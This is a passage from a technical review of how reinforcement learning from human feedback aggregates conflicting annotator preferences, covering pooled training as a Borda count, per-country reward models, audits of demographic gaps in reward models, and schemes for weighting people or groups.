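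However, a group label can matter to a training objective even when it predicts individual choices poorly. Suppose two groups of equal size judge the same pair of responses, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer response 1. The overall split is even, so the variance of a single choice, coded as 1 or 0, is 0.25. Each group's average differs from the overall average by 0.1, so the variance between groups is 0.01. Group membership therefore explains 4% of the variance, and knowing it raises the accuracy of the best guess about a person's choice from 50% to 60%. Yet the two majorities prefer opposite responses, and a policy that always gives response 1 satisfies 60% of the first group and 40% of the second.

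In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that such differences affected who was satisfied. They had groups of 100 people from the US sample choose a model by its average rating, then measured how well that model suited everybody else. When the group was all white, the population was on average at least as satisfied as with a representative group, but non-white participants were less satisfied. When the group was all men, the population was less satisfied than with a representative group.

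Demographic labels seem only weakly informative about preferences on most everyday requests, but useful on a limited set of contested ones, such as those about abortion or immigration. The 3% figure doesn't settle this because it measures which topics people raise, not how they judge the answers. Objectives defined over demographic groups should differ most on contested prompts. On other prompts, an objective defined over individuals, or over groups inferred from the comparisons, can draw on more disagreement.

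Detecting a 60–40 split like the one in the example with reasonable confidence takes around 100 people judging the same pair. With 27 people, about the size of PRISM's average national study, the standard error on a 60% share is 9 percentage points, so the result is barely distinguishable from an even split. The YouGov survey had about 1,000 people per country on each prompt but covered only 60 prompts. PRISM and CoVal have far fewer people on a typical prompt, and Community Alignment guarantees only ten on its shared prompts, so researchers who train on these datasets rely on a reward model to combine evidence across prompts.

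### Reward models for single countries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) tested whether PRISM can support a separate reward model for each country. They used seven countries with more than 20 participants each and left out the US and the UK, whose views they treat as the majority's. Within each country, 85% of participants supplied the training comparisons and the other 15% supplied the test comparisons.

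The method, SCPO, starts from an existing "global" reward model trained on general preference data. It first drops comparisons on which the global model already agrees with the participant, keeping only those where

$$\sigma\big(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_l)\big) < \tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, this keeps only outright disagreements. It then multiplies the loss on each remaining comparison by

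$$W = \min\!\Big(e^{\,(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_l))/\beta},\; 1\Big).$$

At $\beta = 1$, a comparison that the global model gets wrong by one unit has a weight of 0.37, and one that it gets wrong by three units has a weight of 0.05.

The reasoning is that a large clash with the global model is more likely to be an error, or a taste for abusive content, than a cultural difference. Oh and colleagues support this reasoning with one of the most extreme clashes, an answer about slicing cheesecake that ends in stray program code. Another extreme clash involves a blunt opinion about a political party, and it is more debatable whether a reward model should discount a person's liking for that. The weighting gives participants the least influence where they differ most from the global model.

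The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each model predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%. "Ordinary" means fine-tuning on all of a country's training comparisons. The SCPO column for OpenAssistant's model uses filtering and weighting with tuned settings. The SCPO column for Tülu 3 uses weighting alone, which did best on average for that model.

| Country | OpenAssistant, unadapted | OpenAssistant, ordinary | OpenAssistant, SCPO | Tülu 3, unadapted | Tülu 3, ordinary | Tülu 3, SCPO |
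|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 61.8 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 65.0 | 66.6 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 52.7 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
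| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 62.9 | 63.0 |

With the small OpenAssistant model, SCPO gained 4.9 points on average over the unadapted model and 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Mexico gained nearly 12 points, while South Africa and Australia gained almost nothing. In the main comparison, ordinary fine-tuning beat every version of SCPO only in New Zealand. In Israel it beat the untuned versions but not the tuned one. With Tülu 3, a stronger starting point, neither method gained half a point on average.

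The test sets are small, with only six people for a country with 40 participants. Every accuracy that Oh and colleagues report for a single setting in Mexico matches a whole number of correct predictions out of 122, so the Mexican test set apparently holds 122 comparisons. The 12-point gain amounts to about 14 of them. If those comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 4.5 points, and it's larger in practice because a handful of people made them all. The published error bars only cover repeated runs with the training data reshuffled. The tuned settings may also make the method look better than it is, since they gave the best or nearly the best results on the same kind of test comparisons, and the paper describes no separate validation set.

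It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning a country's preferences. Fine-tuning on Chilean comparisons teaches a reward model what Chileans prefer, but it also adapts the model to PRISM's 50-word answers and conversational prompts. Oh and colleagues compared SCPO's filter with a random selection of the same size from the same country, and the filter did better, 63.7% to 60.3%. They didn't compare it with training on another country's data, which would show whether a model trained on Chilean data predicts Chileans' preferences better than one trained on Canadian data.

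A further test used only the comparisons on which the unadapted model disagreed with the participants, so that model scores 0% by construction. The OpenAssistant model got 27% right after ordinary fine-tuning and 29% with tuned SCPO. Training on filtered comparisons without the weights raised this to 63%, but accuracy on all comparisons fell to 47%, worse than guessing. The country models therefore mostly repeat the unadapted model's choices, and training them on the exceptions can make them less accurate overall.

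For a check outside PRISM, Oh and colleagues compared their reward models with national survey answers in GlobalOpinionQA. They scored each answer option, compared the resulting distribution with the shares of respondents who chose each option, and reported one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. That distance is the square root of

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q') + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q'), \qquad q' = \tfrac12(p+q),$$

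and is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ match. Averaged over Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, the similarity was 83.0% for the unadapted model, 83.3% for a rival method called group preference optimization, and 89.7% for SCPO. Chile, Mexico and Canada each gained about nine points, and Australia lost slightly.

The improvement is encouraging, since none of the survey questions were in the training data. But the percentages make the match look closer than it is. With logarithms to base 2, if a country splits 60 to 40 on a question and a model predicts 40 to 60, their similarity is 83%. For 56 to 44 against 44 to 56, it is about 90%. A model can therefore score well and still predict the wrong majority. It might also improve by making its scores less extreme, without learning anything about Chile. The choice of countries favours the method too. The survey data lack South Africa,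 but Oh and colleagues left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary fine-tuning had done better there. After tuning, that was no longer true for Israel.

The more serious problem for aggregation is that these estimates differ on which country is worst served. Accuracy is lowest for Mexico with the unadapted OpenAssistant model, for Chile after tuned SCPO (by less than half a point), and for Mexico again with Tülu 3 (by a wide margin). Accuracy isn't utility, but a max-min rule built on such unstable estimates could protect different countries depending on the reward model.

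### Predicting what a community prefers

Instead of training a reward model for each group, one can describe the group to a capable language model and ask what its members would like. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested this on subreddits, Reddit's topic-based forums, with 12,149 questions drawn from 6,919 of them. For each question, the model receives a written profile of the subreddit, a post and about four comments, and must pick the comment that the subreddit's members favoured most.

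The 17 models that Lin and Wei tested were right about 30% to 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. DeepSeek-V3 did best at 40.3%, ahead of GPT-4o at 38.6% and Grok-4 at 37.3%. The models did worse at predicting how support was spread over all the comments. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree fully and 0 if they are unrelated, never exceeded 0.17. The reverse task was much easier. Given a post, its comments and the pattern of support, GPT-4o picked the right community from a list 84% of the time, probably because the subject of a post often gives the community away, even to a model that predicts the community's preferences poorly.

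Votes on Reddit are an imperfect record of preference. Early comments get more attention, and the site publishes only the difference between votes for and against, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the numbers on each side statistically. No model could reach 100% on such data. The newest models tested date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. A subreddit is a self-selected group with shared interests, which should make its preferences easier to predict than those of a country or an age group.

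Models did better with raw conversations from the community than with a summary, and better with a summary than with basic details about the subreddit. They did worst on communities with few subscribers, where a poor estimate does the most damage to an objective meant to protect small groups.

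## Pooled training and the people it serves

Pooled training skips the difficult step of estimating what each group prefers, so it works even on datasets that don't identify their annotators. It still has to combine the annotators' conflicting preferences into a single reward, and several results since 2023 show how it does this.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response $a$ to response $b$ by 2 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer $b$ by 5. The average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so a person-weighted average favours $b$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, members of the majority pick $a$ 88% of the time and members of the minority pick it 0.7% of the time. The share of comparisons that $a$ wins is

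$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-5) \approx 0.528 + 0.003 = 0.531.$$

Pooled training therefore puts $a$ ahead, by $\log(0.531/0.469) \approx 0.125$.

The minority loses because comparisons record strong preferences poorly. Someone with a preference gap of 2 already picks their favourite 88% of the time, and a gap of 5 raises this to 99.3%. Widening the gap further adds less than one percentage point.

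More data wouldn't help, because a different population could produce the same anonymous data. If every annotator preferred $a$ by 0.125 units, $a$ would also win 53.1% of the comparisons, but average utility would favour $a$ instead of $b$. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. Their proof assumes that people always pick the response they like better. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry.

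### Why the pooled ranking is a Borda count

With three or more responses, one set of scores usually can't reproduce every win rate at once. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of comparisons between $a$ and $c$ that $a$ wins, and let $r$ be the fitted reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. At the minimum of the pooled loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero, so every response $a$ satisfies

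$$\sum_{c\neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c\neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side adds up the win rates that the reward predicts for $a$, and the right side adds up the actual win rates of $a$. Adding one half to both sides, for a comparison of $a$ with itself, turns the left side into $\sum_c \sigma(r(a)-r(c))$ over all responses, which is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every response $a$. A response with a higher total win rate therefore has a higher score. A penalty on large scores, which developers often add, doesn't change the ranking.

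Ranking options by average win rate is the Borda count, which in an election gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this score equals an average of percentiles. If a person likes a response better than 90% of the alternatives, that person contributes about 0.9 to the response's average, however strongly they prefer it.

One paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for richer students, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college. The paper also gives the opposing argument that a rule which fully accounts for how strongly people feel could be dangerous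 if a small group has extreme preferences.

The people who lose aren't always a minority. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large types of reader who judge summaries.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Pooled training ranks the medium summary first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. But it has the lowest average utility, and two thirds of the readers strongly prefer a different summary.

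Pooled and average rankings agree if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response (with a mild condition on its shape). This describes annotators who differ at random. In the 60/40 example, by contrast, the majority's gap is 2.8 units above the average gap and the minority's is 4.2 units below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking can differ from the average ranking even if most people prefer the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

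The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the annotators see. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large types of people and three responses, whose average utilities are 4.5, 5 and 4. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the second response ranks first, as it does by average utility. If the third response makes up 4%, and the people and their tastes stay the same, the first response overtakes the second, because it beats the third 57% of the time and the second does so only 52% of the time.

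To see how often the mix of alternatives affects the Borda ranking, researchers estimated utilities for the answer options to 1,519 questions from Pew surveys. Most rankings held under every mix, but a different mix would change the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change the ranking. In one survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With all alternatives equally common, the Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, although it was only the second or third choice within each group (Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning). Average utility ranked "not at all likely" first. These results come from survey answers, not chatbot responses.

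### The variance term

Shirali and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the difference between pooling and averaging. Let $\Delta$ be one person's utility gap between two responses, and $\bar\Delta$ the average gap. Expanding the logistic function around $\bar\Delta$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

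The left side is the share observed in the pooled training comparisons. The first term on the right is the share from which the average utility could be recovered. The second derivative $\sigma''$ has the opposite sign to $\bar\Delta$, so disagreement pulls the observed share towards 50%.

The formula is accurate only when people's gaps don't vary too widely. If 60% of people prefer $a$ by 0.5 and 40% prefer $b$ by 1, the average gap is −0.1 and the variance is 0.54. The formula's first term is 47.5%, the full formula gives 47.8%, and the true share is 48.1%. Pooling and averaging both favour $b$, so pooling does little harm when preferences are weak. In the original example, the variance is 11.76, and the formula gives 79% when the true share is 53%. The formula correctly raises the share above its first term, but by far too much.

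Shirali and colleagues measure pooling against average utility because a weighted sum is essentially the only rule whose ranking of responses doesn't depend on the zero point of each person's utility scale, which can't be determined from comparisons. Rankings under max-min and Nash welfare do depend on it. In their weighted sum, Shirali and colleagues give everyone the same weight, which makes it equivalent to an average.

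Developers can estimate the variance if they know which comparisons came from the same person. If each annotator judged the pair twice and everybody preferred $a$ by 0.125, an annotator would pick $a$ both times in 28% of cases. In the 60/40 population, the figure would be 47%, because most members of the majority would pick $a$ twice. Developers need only a pseudonymous ID for each annotator, not their country or age.

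To test how much pooling reduces accuracy in a real model, Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic HH as if three types of annotator had judged it, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. A pooled reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, and a pooled DPO policy did so for 67.4%. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. This works because the probability that all types choose the same text is the product of their individual probabilities, so the log-odds of agreeing on one text rather than the other equal the sum of the types' utility gaps. However, the method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss applied directly to the policy must discard these comparisons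 to recover the average reward reliably. The types were invented and differed only in the length they preferred, so the experiment doesn't show how much pooling harms real annotators.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect disagreement without annotator IDs by fitting a range of utilities to each response instead of one score. They applied this method to Anthropic HH, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The responses explained 53% of the variation in fitted utility in the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. An ordinary pooled model also scored the harmful response higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels. The fitted ranges depend on an assumed shape for the distribution, since Shirali and colleagues prove that,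 in general, standard estimators can't recover the variance from anonymous data.

### Answering by drawing a labeler at random

A 2026 result by Wojtowicz and colleagues concerns people's welfare rather than rankings. They assume that a fixed list of numerical features describes each response and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. They also assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that users later ask the same mix of queries the annotators judged. The deployed model chooses between two responses with the probability that its fitted scores imply.

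Under these assumptions, the pooled model gives every person the same expected welfare as a lottery that, for each query, draws one of the people who labelled it and returns that person's choice. The proof again sets the slope of the pooled loss to zero. This makes the model's choice probabilities match the label frequencies once both are multiplied by the features and averaged over queries. Welfare depends only on those averages, so any differences between the model and the lottery on individual queries cancel out over all queries.

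In the 60/40 example, the model and the lottery both return $a$ 53.1% of the time. Relative to a coin toss, welfare is about +0.06 for each member of the majority and −0.16 for each member of the minority, for an average of −0.02. Always choosing $b$ would give each majority member −1 and each minority member +2.5, for an average of +0.4.

The lottery is somewhat appealing as a compromise because a 40% minority gets its preferred response on roughly 40% of contested queries when people choose decisively. But training can remove this proportionality. If $a$ and $b$ start equally likely and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is small ($\beta = 0.1$), the policy chooses $a$ 78% of the time, and a member of the minority is then at −1.4. The equivalence therefore describes a model that samples at the fitted odds, while the Borda result indicates which response wins as training pushes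 the policy further.

Both results affect whether annotators have a reason to label honestly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the lottery, annotators who always pick their favourite have nothing to gain by lying. But an annotator who wavers, picking the response they prefer 88% of the time, can gain by picking it every time.

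Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, such a lottery gives only a tiny fraction of the average welfare that the best model would. This happens when a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else has a weak opposite preference. They found no pattern this extreme in four real datasets, including Community Alignment.

### How pooling sets the weights

The weights in the lottery are shares of comparisons. If person $i$ contributes $c_i$ comparisons of $a$ and $b$ and picks $a$ with probability $p_i$, then $a$ wins a share of

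$$\frac{\sum_i c_i\,p_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

In the 60/40 example, $a$ stays ahead only while the majority supplies more than 56.4% of the comparisons. If each minority member labels twice as many pairs as each majority member, the minority supplies 57% of the labels and $b$ wins 62% of the time, even though nobody's preferences have changed and no developer has chosen new weights.

In PRISM, a group's share of the data depends mainly on how many people are in the group. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) count 892 White participants, who account for 65% of all conversation turns, and 12 Middle Eastern or Arab participants, who account for 1%. The number of turns per person varies much less, with about 20 for White participants and 17 for Black participants. The amount each person contributes matters more in Anthropic HH, where a few annotators were very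 active.

The groups' weights also change from prompt to prompt. If only one group writes about a subject, its members supply all the labels on it. Careless labelling reduces a group's influence too. If members of the minority pick at random on 30% of their comparisons, $a$ wins 59% of all comparisons instead of 53%, although the minority prefers $b$ as strongly as before. In their work on max-min training, Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how badly a single reward must serve a minority group.

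### An audit of nine reward models

Li and colleagues tested nine ready-made reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on PRISM to find out whose preferences the models agree with. Eight came with a description of their training data, which didn't include PRISM. These models learned from other people's comparisons, mostly without any record of who those people were. According to Li and colleagues, earlier audits covered only one or two attributes each, and some used synthetic data.

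Each participant's slider scores were used to form pairs of responses. Agreement is the share of pairs in which a reward model gave the higher score to the response the participant rated higher. For each of nine attributes, the gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

| Attribute | Groups | People in smallest group | Mean gap over nine models, in points | Range across models |
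|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 |

Differences by ethnicity were statistically significant for all nine models, and differences by religion and location were significant for eight. But the tests treat every comparison as independent, even though a single participant contributes dozens of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest.

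Training data appear to affect the gaps between groups. Two of the reward models started from the same Mistral model but were trained on different datasets, and their gaps by location were 8.1 and 5.1 points. The largest model had the smallest gaps for age and ethnicity but the largest gap for religion, so Li and colleagues' other suggestion, that larger models are fairer, is doubtful.

In a second test, Li and colleagues asked strong language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, in at most 50 words, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers given as non-religious people scored −6.3 on average, compared with −7.1 for Muslims and −7.2 for Buddhists. Answers given as people in the US scored −5.3, compared with −6.1 for Latin America. No Buddhist judged the answers, so the reward model was scoring a language model's impression of a Buddhist,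 which may be a caricature.

Li and colleagues also scored English versions of civic statements from several countries. Italian, German and French statements scored higher than Canadian and Australian ones. They treat this as support for the PRISM findings, but the support is weak because the statements differ in content and the scores don't measure agreement with anyone's preferences.

### Repairing a reward model

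The repair that Li and colleagues propose, FaRM, fine-tunes an existing reward model on pairs of answers written in the voices of different groups. For a pair $y_1, y_2$, it minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters. The first term pushes the two scores together and the second keeps the model close to where it started. At $\lambda=0$, a model that gives every answer the same score would be optimal.

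| Measure | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement gap, in points | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Hard chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The gap fell by more than 40% for both models, and the general scores fell by 3 to 11 points. Li and colleagues trained with several values of $\lambda$ and reported results for the model that did best on the test data, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

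The gap between groups can shrink without anyone being better off. Suppose a reward model agrees with one group 64% of the time and with another 58%. If it chooses at random on half of all pairs, agreement falls to 57% and 54%, and the gap halves. Li and colleagues state that agreement rose for some poorly matched groups and fell slightly for some well-matched ones. If so, FaRM does more than lower agreement for everyone. The gap alone can't distinguish these two outcomes, and a max-min objective would be based on the worst-group result instead.

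### Small, unusual or badly measured groups

Pooled training serves a group poorly when the group's preferences differ from the pooled ones and it has too few labels to change them. If the three Sikh participants in PRISM wanted the same answers as everybody else, a pooled reward would serve them equally well despite their small number.

The religion gap is hard to interpret because some groups have so few participants. The three Sikh participants supply about 140 comparisons, and there are only five Hindus, six followers of folk religions and ten Buddhists. If a reward model's agreement rate were 60% for all ten religious groups and every comparison were independent, chance alone would still produce an average gap of about seven points. In practice the gap from chance would be larger, because each person makes many related comparisons. More than half of the observed 11.6 points could therefore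 be noise. Testing nine models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because all nine are tested on the same few participants. The same caution applies to the small country tests by Oh and colleagues.

The location gap is better evidence of unusual tastes. With 43 people in the smallest group, the same calculation gives a gap of about two points by chance, but the observed gap is 5.9. The 114 participants in Africa were among the groups whose stated priorities for a good answer differed most from those of other groups. Black participants, most of whom were presumably in Africa, put more weight on creativity, diversity and personalisation. Yet participants in Africa gave PRISM's models an average score of 71 out of 100, the highest of the nine regions, while those in the Middle East gave 61, the lowest. Unusual priorities evidently don't always go with low ratings, although regional differences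 in how people use the slider may explain part of the difference in scores.

To separate sampling noise from real differences in preference, researchers could draw random samples of three to ten people from the large groups and measure how much agreement varies between samples. If it varied as much between samples of Christians as it does between the Sikh, Hindu and Buddhist groups, the small religious groups' results would give no reason to think that reward models serve them worse.

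## Averaging with chosen weights for each person or group

In pooled training, a person's influence depends on how many comparisons they supplied. Developers can choose the weights instead, usually by multiplying the loss on each comparison by a number that depends on who made the comparison. They then have to decide whether to count people equally, count groups equally, or match the make-up of some population.

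### Four sets of weights for the same data

Suppose person $i$ supplies $N_i$ comparisons, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the logistic loss on the $j$-th of them. A weighted loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,L_i(\theta), \qquad L_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\ell_{ij}(\theta), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Dividing by $N_i$ gives each person one average loss $L_i$, however much they labelled. The weight on that loss is $w_i$. Pooled training corresponds to $w_i = N_i/\sum_k N_k$. With $n$ people, equal weight per person means $w_i = 1/n$. With $G$ groups and $n_g$ people in group $g$, equal weight per group means $w_i = 1/(G\,n_g)$ for each member of $g$. To match a population in which group $g$ has share $t_g$, developers set $w_i = t_g/n_g$.

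Suppose group A has 900 people who made 20 comparisons each, and group B has 100 people who made 60 each. Members of A pick the first of two responses 60% of the time, and members of B pick it 20% of the time.

| Weights | Total weight of group B | Weight of one member of B, relative to one member of A | Weighted share for the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 25% | 3 | 50% |
| Equal per person | 10% | 1 | 56% |
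| Equal per group | 50% | 9 | 40% |
| Population with 30% in group B | 30% | 3.9 | 48% |

The first response wins with equal weight per person and loses with equal weight per group, although nobody's preferences differ between the rows.

If each person has equal weight, redrawing the boundaries between groups doesn't change the result. But equal weighting reproduces any bias in recruitment, so if most annotators are young men, their preferences dominate. Population weights correct for this bias, but developers must first choose the population. For an assistant with users in many countries, they could choose its current users, the adults of one country or the adults of the world, and each choice gives different weights.

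Unequal weights also make the estimates noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of people, $n$, when all weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. If PRISM's 892 White participants and 12 Middle Eastern or Arab participants are given equal weight as groups, each of the 12 counts about 74 times as much as a White participant, and the 904 people provide about as much information as 47 equally weighted ones.

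When people contribute similar amounts, dividing by $N_i$ changes little. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated the same summary statistic for 44 cases twice, once weighting pairs equally and once weighting annotators equally, and the results differed by less than one point in every category. The comparison covers few cases and doesn't involve a trained model.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) tested equal weight per group on simulated data, dividing the loss on each comparison by the number of comparisons from that group. The simulation had two groups, 300 comparisons and a simple log-linear policy instead of a language model. Equal weights corrected for a shortage of data, but not for preferences that were harder to learn. They helped most when the groups differed only in how much data they had, and for the worse-off group they then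 came fairly close to a method that adapts the weights during training. When the groups were the same size but had different responses in their data, equal weights had no effect, because every comparison already had the same weight. When the groups differed in both respects, equal weights fell well short of the adaptive method.

### Weighted comparisons and averaged utilities

Weighting the comparisons can favor a different response than averaging utilities. In the earlier example, a majority prefers response $a$ by 2 units and a minority prefers $b$ by 5. If developers fit a utility function for each side and average the two, $b$ wins once the minority's weight exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. If they put the same weights on the comparisons and fit a single reward, the threshold is about 44%, as in pooled training. For any minority weight between 29% and 44%, averaging utilities favors $b$, while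 weighting the comparisons favors $a$.

The weighted loss still compresses strong preferences, so the chosen weights fix how much each person counts in a Borda-style ranking. The averaged objective requires a separate utility for each person or group. Most experiments in this area weight the comparisons instead, which is simpler and works with DPO.

### Letting a sample choose for the population

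Developers give no weight to people they don't recruit, which is the extreme case of unequal weighting. Kirk and colleagues studied how this affects the people left out. Ideally, they would have trained a language model on feedback from each sample of people and measured how well it suited everyone else. They approximated this without training by having each sample choose one of PRISM's 21 existing models.

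They first averaged each participant's opening-turn scores for each model, ignoring models the participant never saw. They then drew a random sample of participants with replacement and selected the model with the highest average across the sample, giving each person equal weight. They measured that model's average score in the whole population and in three groups: women and non-binary people, non-white people, and people under 45. They repeated the procedure many times for each type of sample to obtain a distribution of outcomes.

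Samples of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people came from the whole census-matched US group. The probability of choosing a model with lower average welfare rose as the sample shrank. Larger samples appeared to have first-order stochastic dominance over smaller ones, meaning they were at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare.

Small samples do badly because their averages are noisy. In random subsets of PRISM, a sample of 100 people contains about 63 who rated any given model, and a sample of 10 contains about 6. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of a model's average is about 4 points with 63 raters and 12 points with 6. The charts of average welfare run only from about 60 to 75 points, so with a sample of ten people, the highest-scoring of the 21 models is likely to have benefited from chance.

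Three other types of sample each had 100 people from a single group: men, white people, or people aged 45 and over. Kirk and colleagues report that sampling from a single group tended to lower the welfare of people outside it, even when the population's average didn't fall, as with the all-white samples described earlier.

An average can rise while a minority loses. If 70% of a population is white, a model that scores 1 point higher with white people and 2 points lower with everyone else raises the average by 0.1 points. If that model was trained only on white annotators' preferences, anyone who checks only the average would conclude that recruiting no one else had done no harm.

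The results were similar in the UK sample, and also when Kirk and colleagues filled in the missing ratings statistically. Counting how often a participant ranked the model first when it was among the answers shown, which doesn't depend on how people use the slider, also gave similar results. But the simulation can't show whether men like different answers from women, or start different conversations and so pick models that are good at those subjects.

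The samples are also too small to represent traits that nobody measured, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge. And the choosers overlap with the people whose welfare is measured. About half of the 473 people in the balanced US and UK samples are from the US, so 100 draws with replacement include roughly 80 different people, about a third of the US group. When welfare is measured across the whole population, this overlap favours the larger representative samples, because their members are partly choosing for themselves. It doesn't affect the results for men choosing for non-men, or for white people choosing for non-white people.

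### Training on one group's ratings

Kirk and colleagues had considered training models on different groups' feedback beyond the scope of their study, but Ali and colleagues did this using DPO. They trained models on ratings from either women or men, either liberals or conservatives, and either white or Black participants, with the same number of ratings from both groups in each pair. They repeated each comparison on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

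The groups rated the answers differently, and the models trained on their ratings behaved differently too. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved the toxicity measure by 3.4 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' improved emotional awareness by 5.0 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' improved it by 4.7 points.

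"Improved" here refers to how toxic or emotionally aware the models' answers were. The study didn't ask conservatives whether they preferred the model trained on conservative ratings. When a group already finds most answers emotionally aware, training on its ratings has less to correct, so the lower score may simply reflect a different standard. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was between 0.33 and 0.44 for the toxicity ratings within each group.

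Developers can also change people's weights before training begins by replacing several ratings of an answer with the majority's rating. Suppose that 30% of people hold a minority view and three random people rate each answer. The minority view would win the vote on only about 22% of answers, which would become its share of the training signal, and more raters per answer would lower that share further. In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority votes did.

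### A panel drawn by lot

The most direct test of population weights on PRISM is Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO). In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) based the method on sortition, the lottery with demographic quotas that citizens' assemblies use to choose their members.

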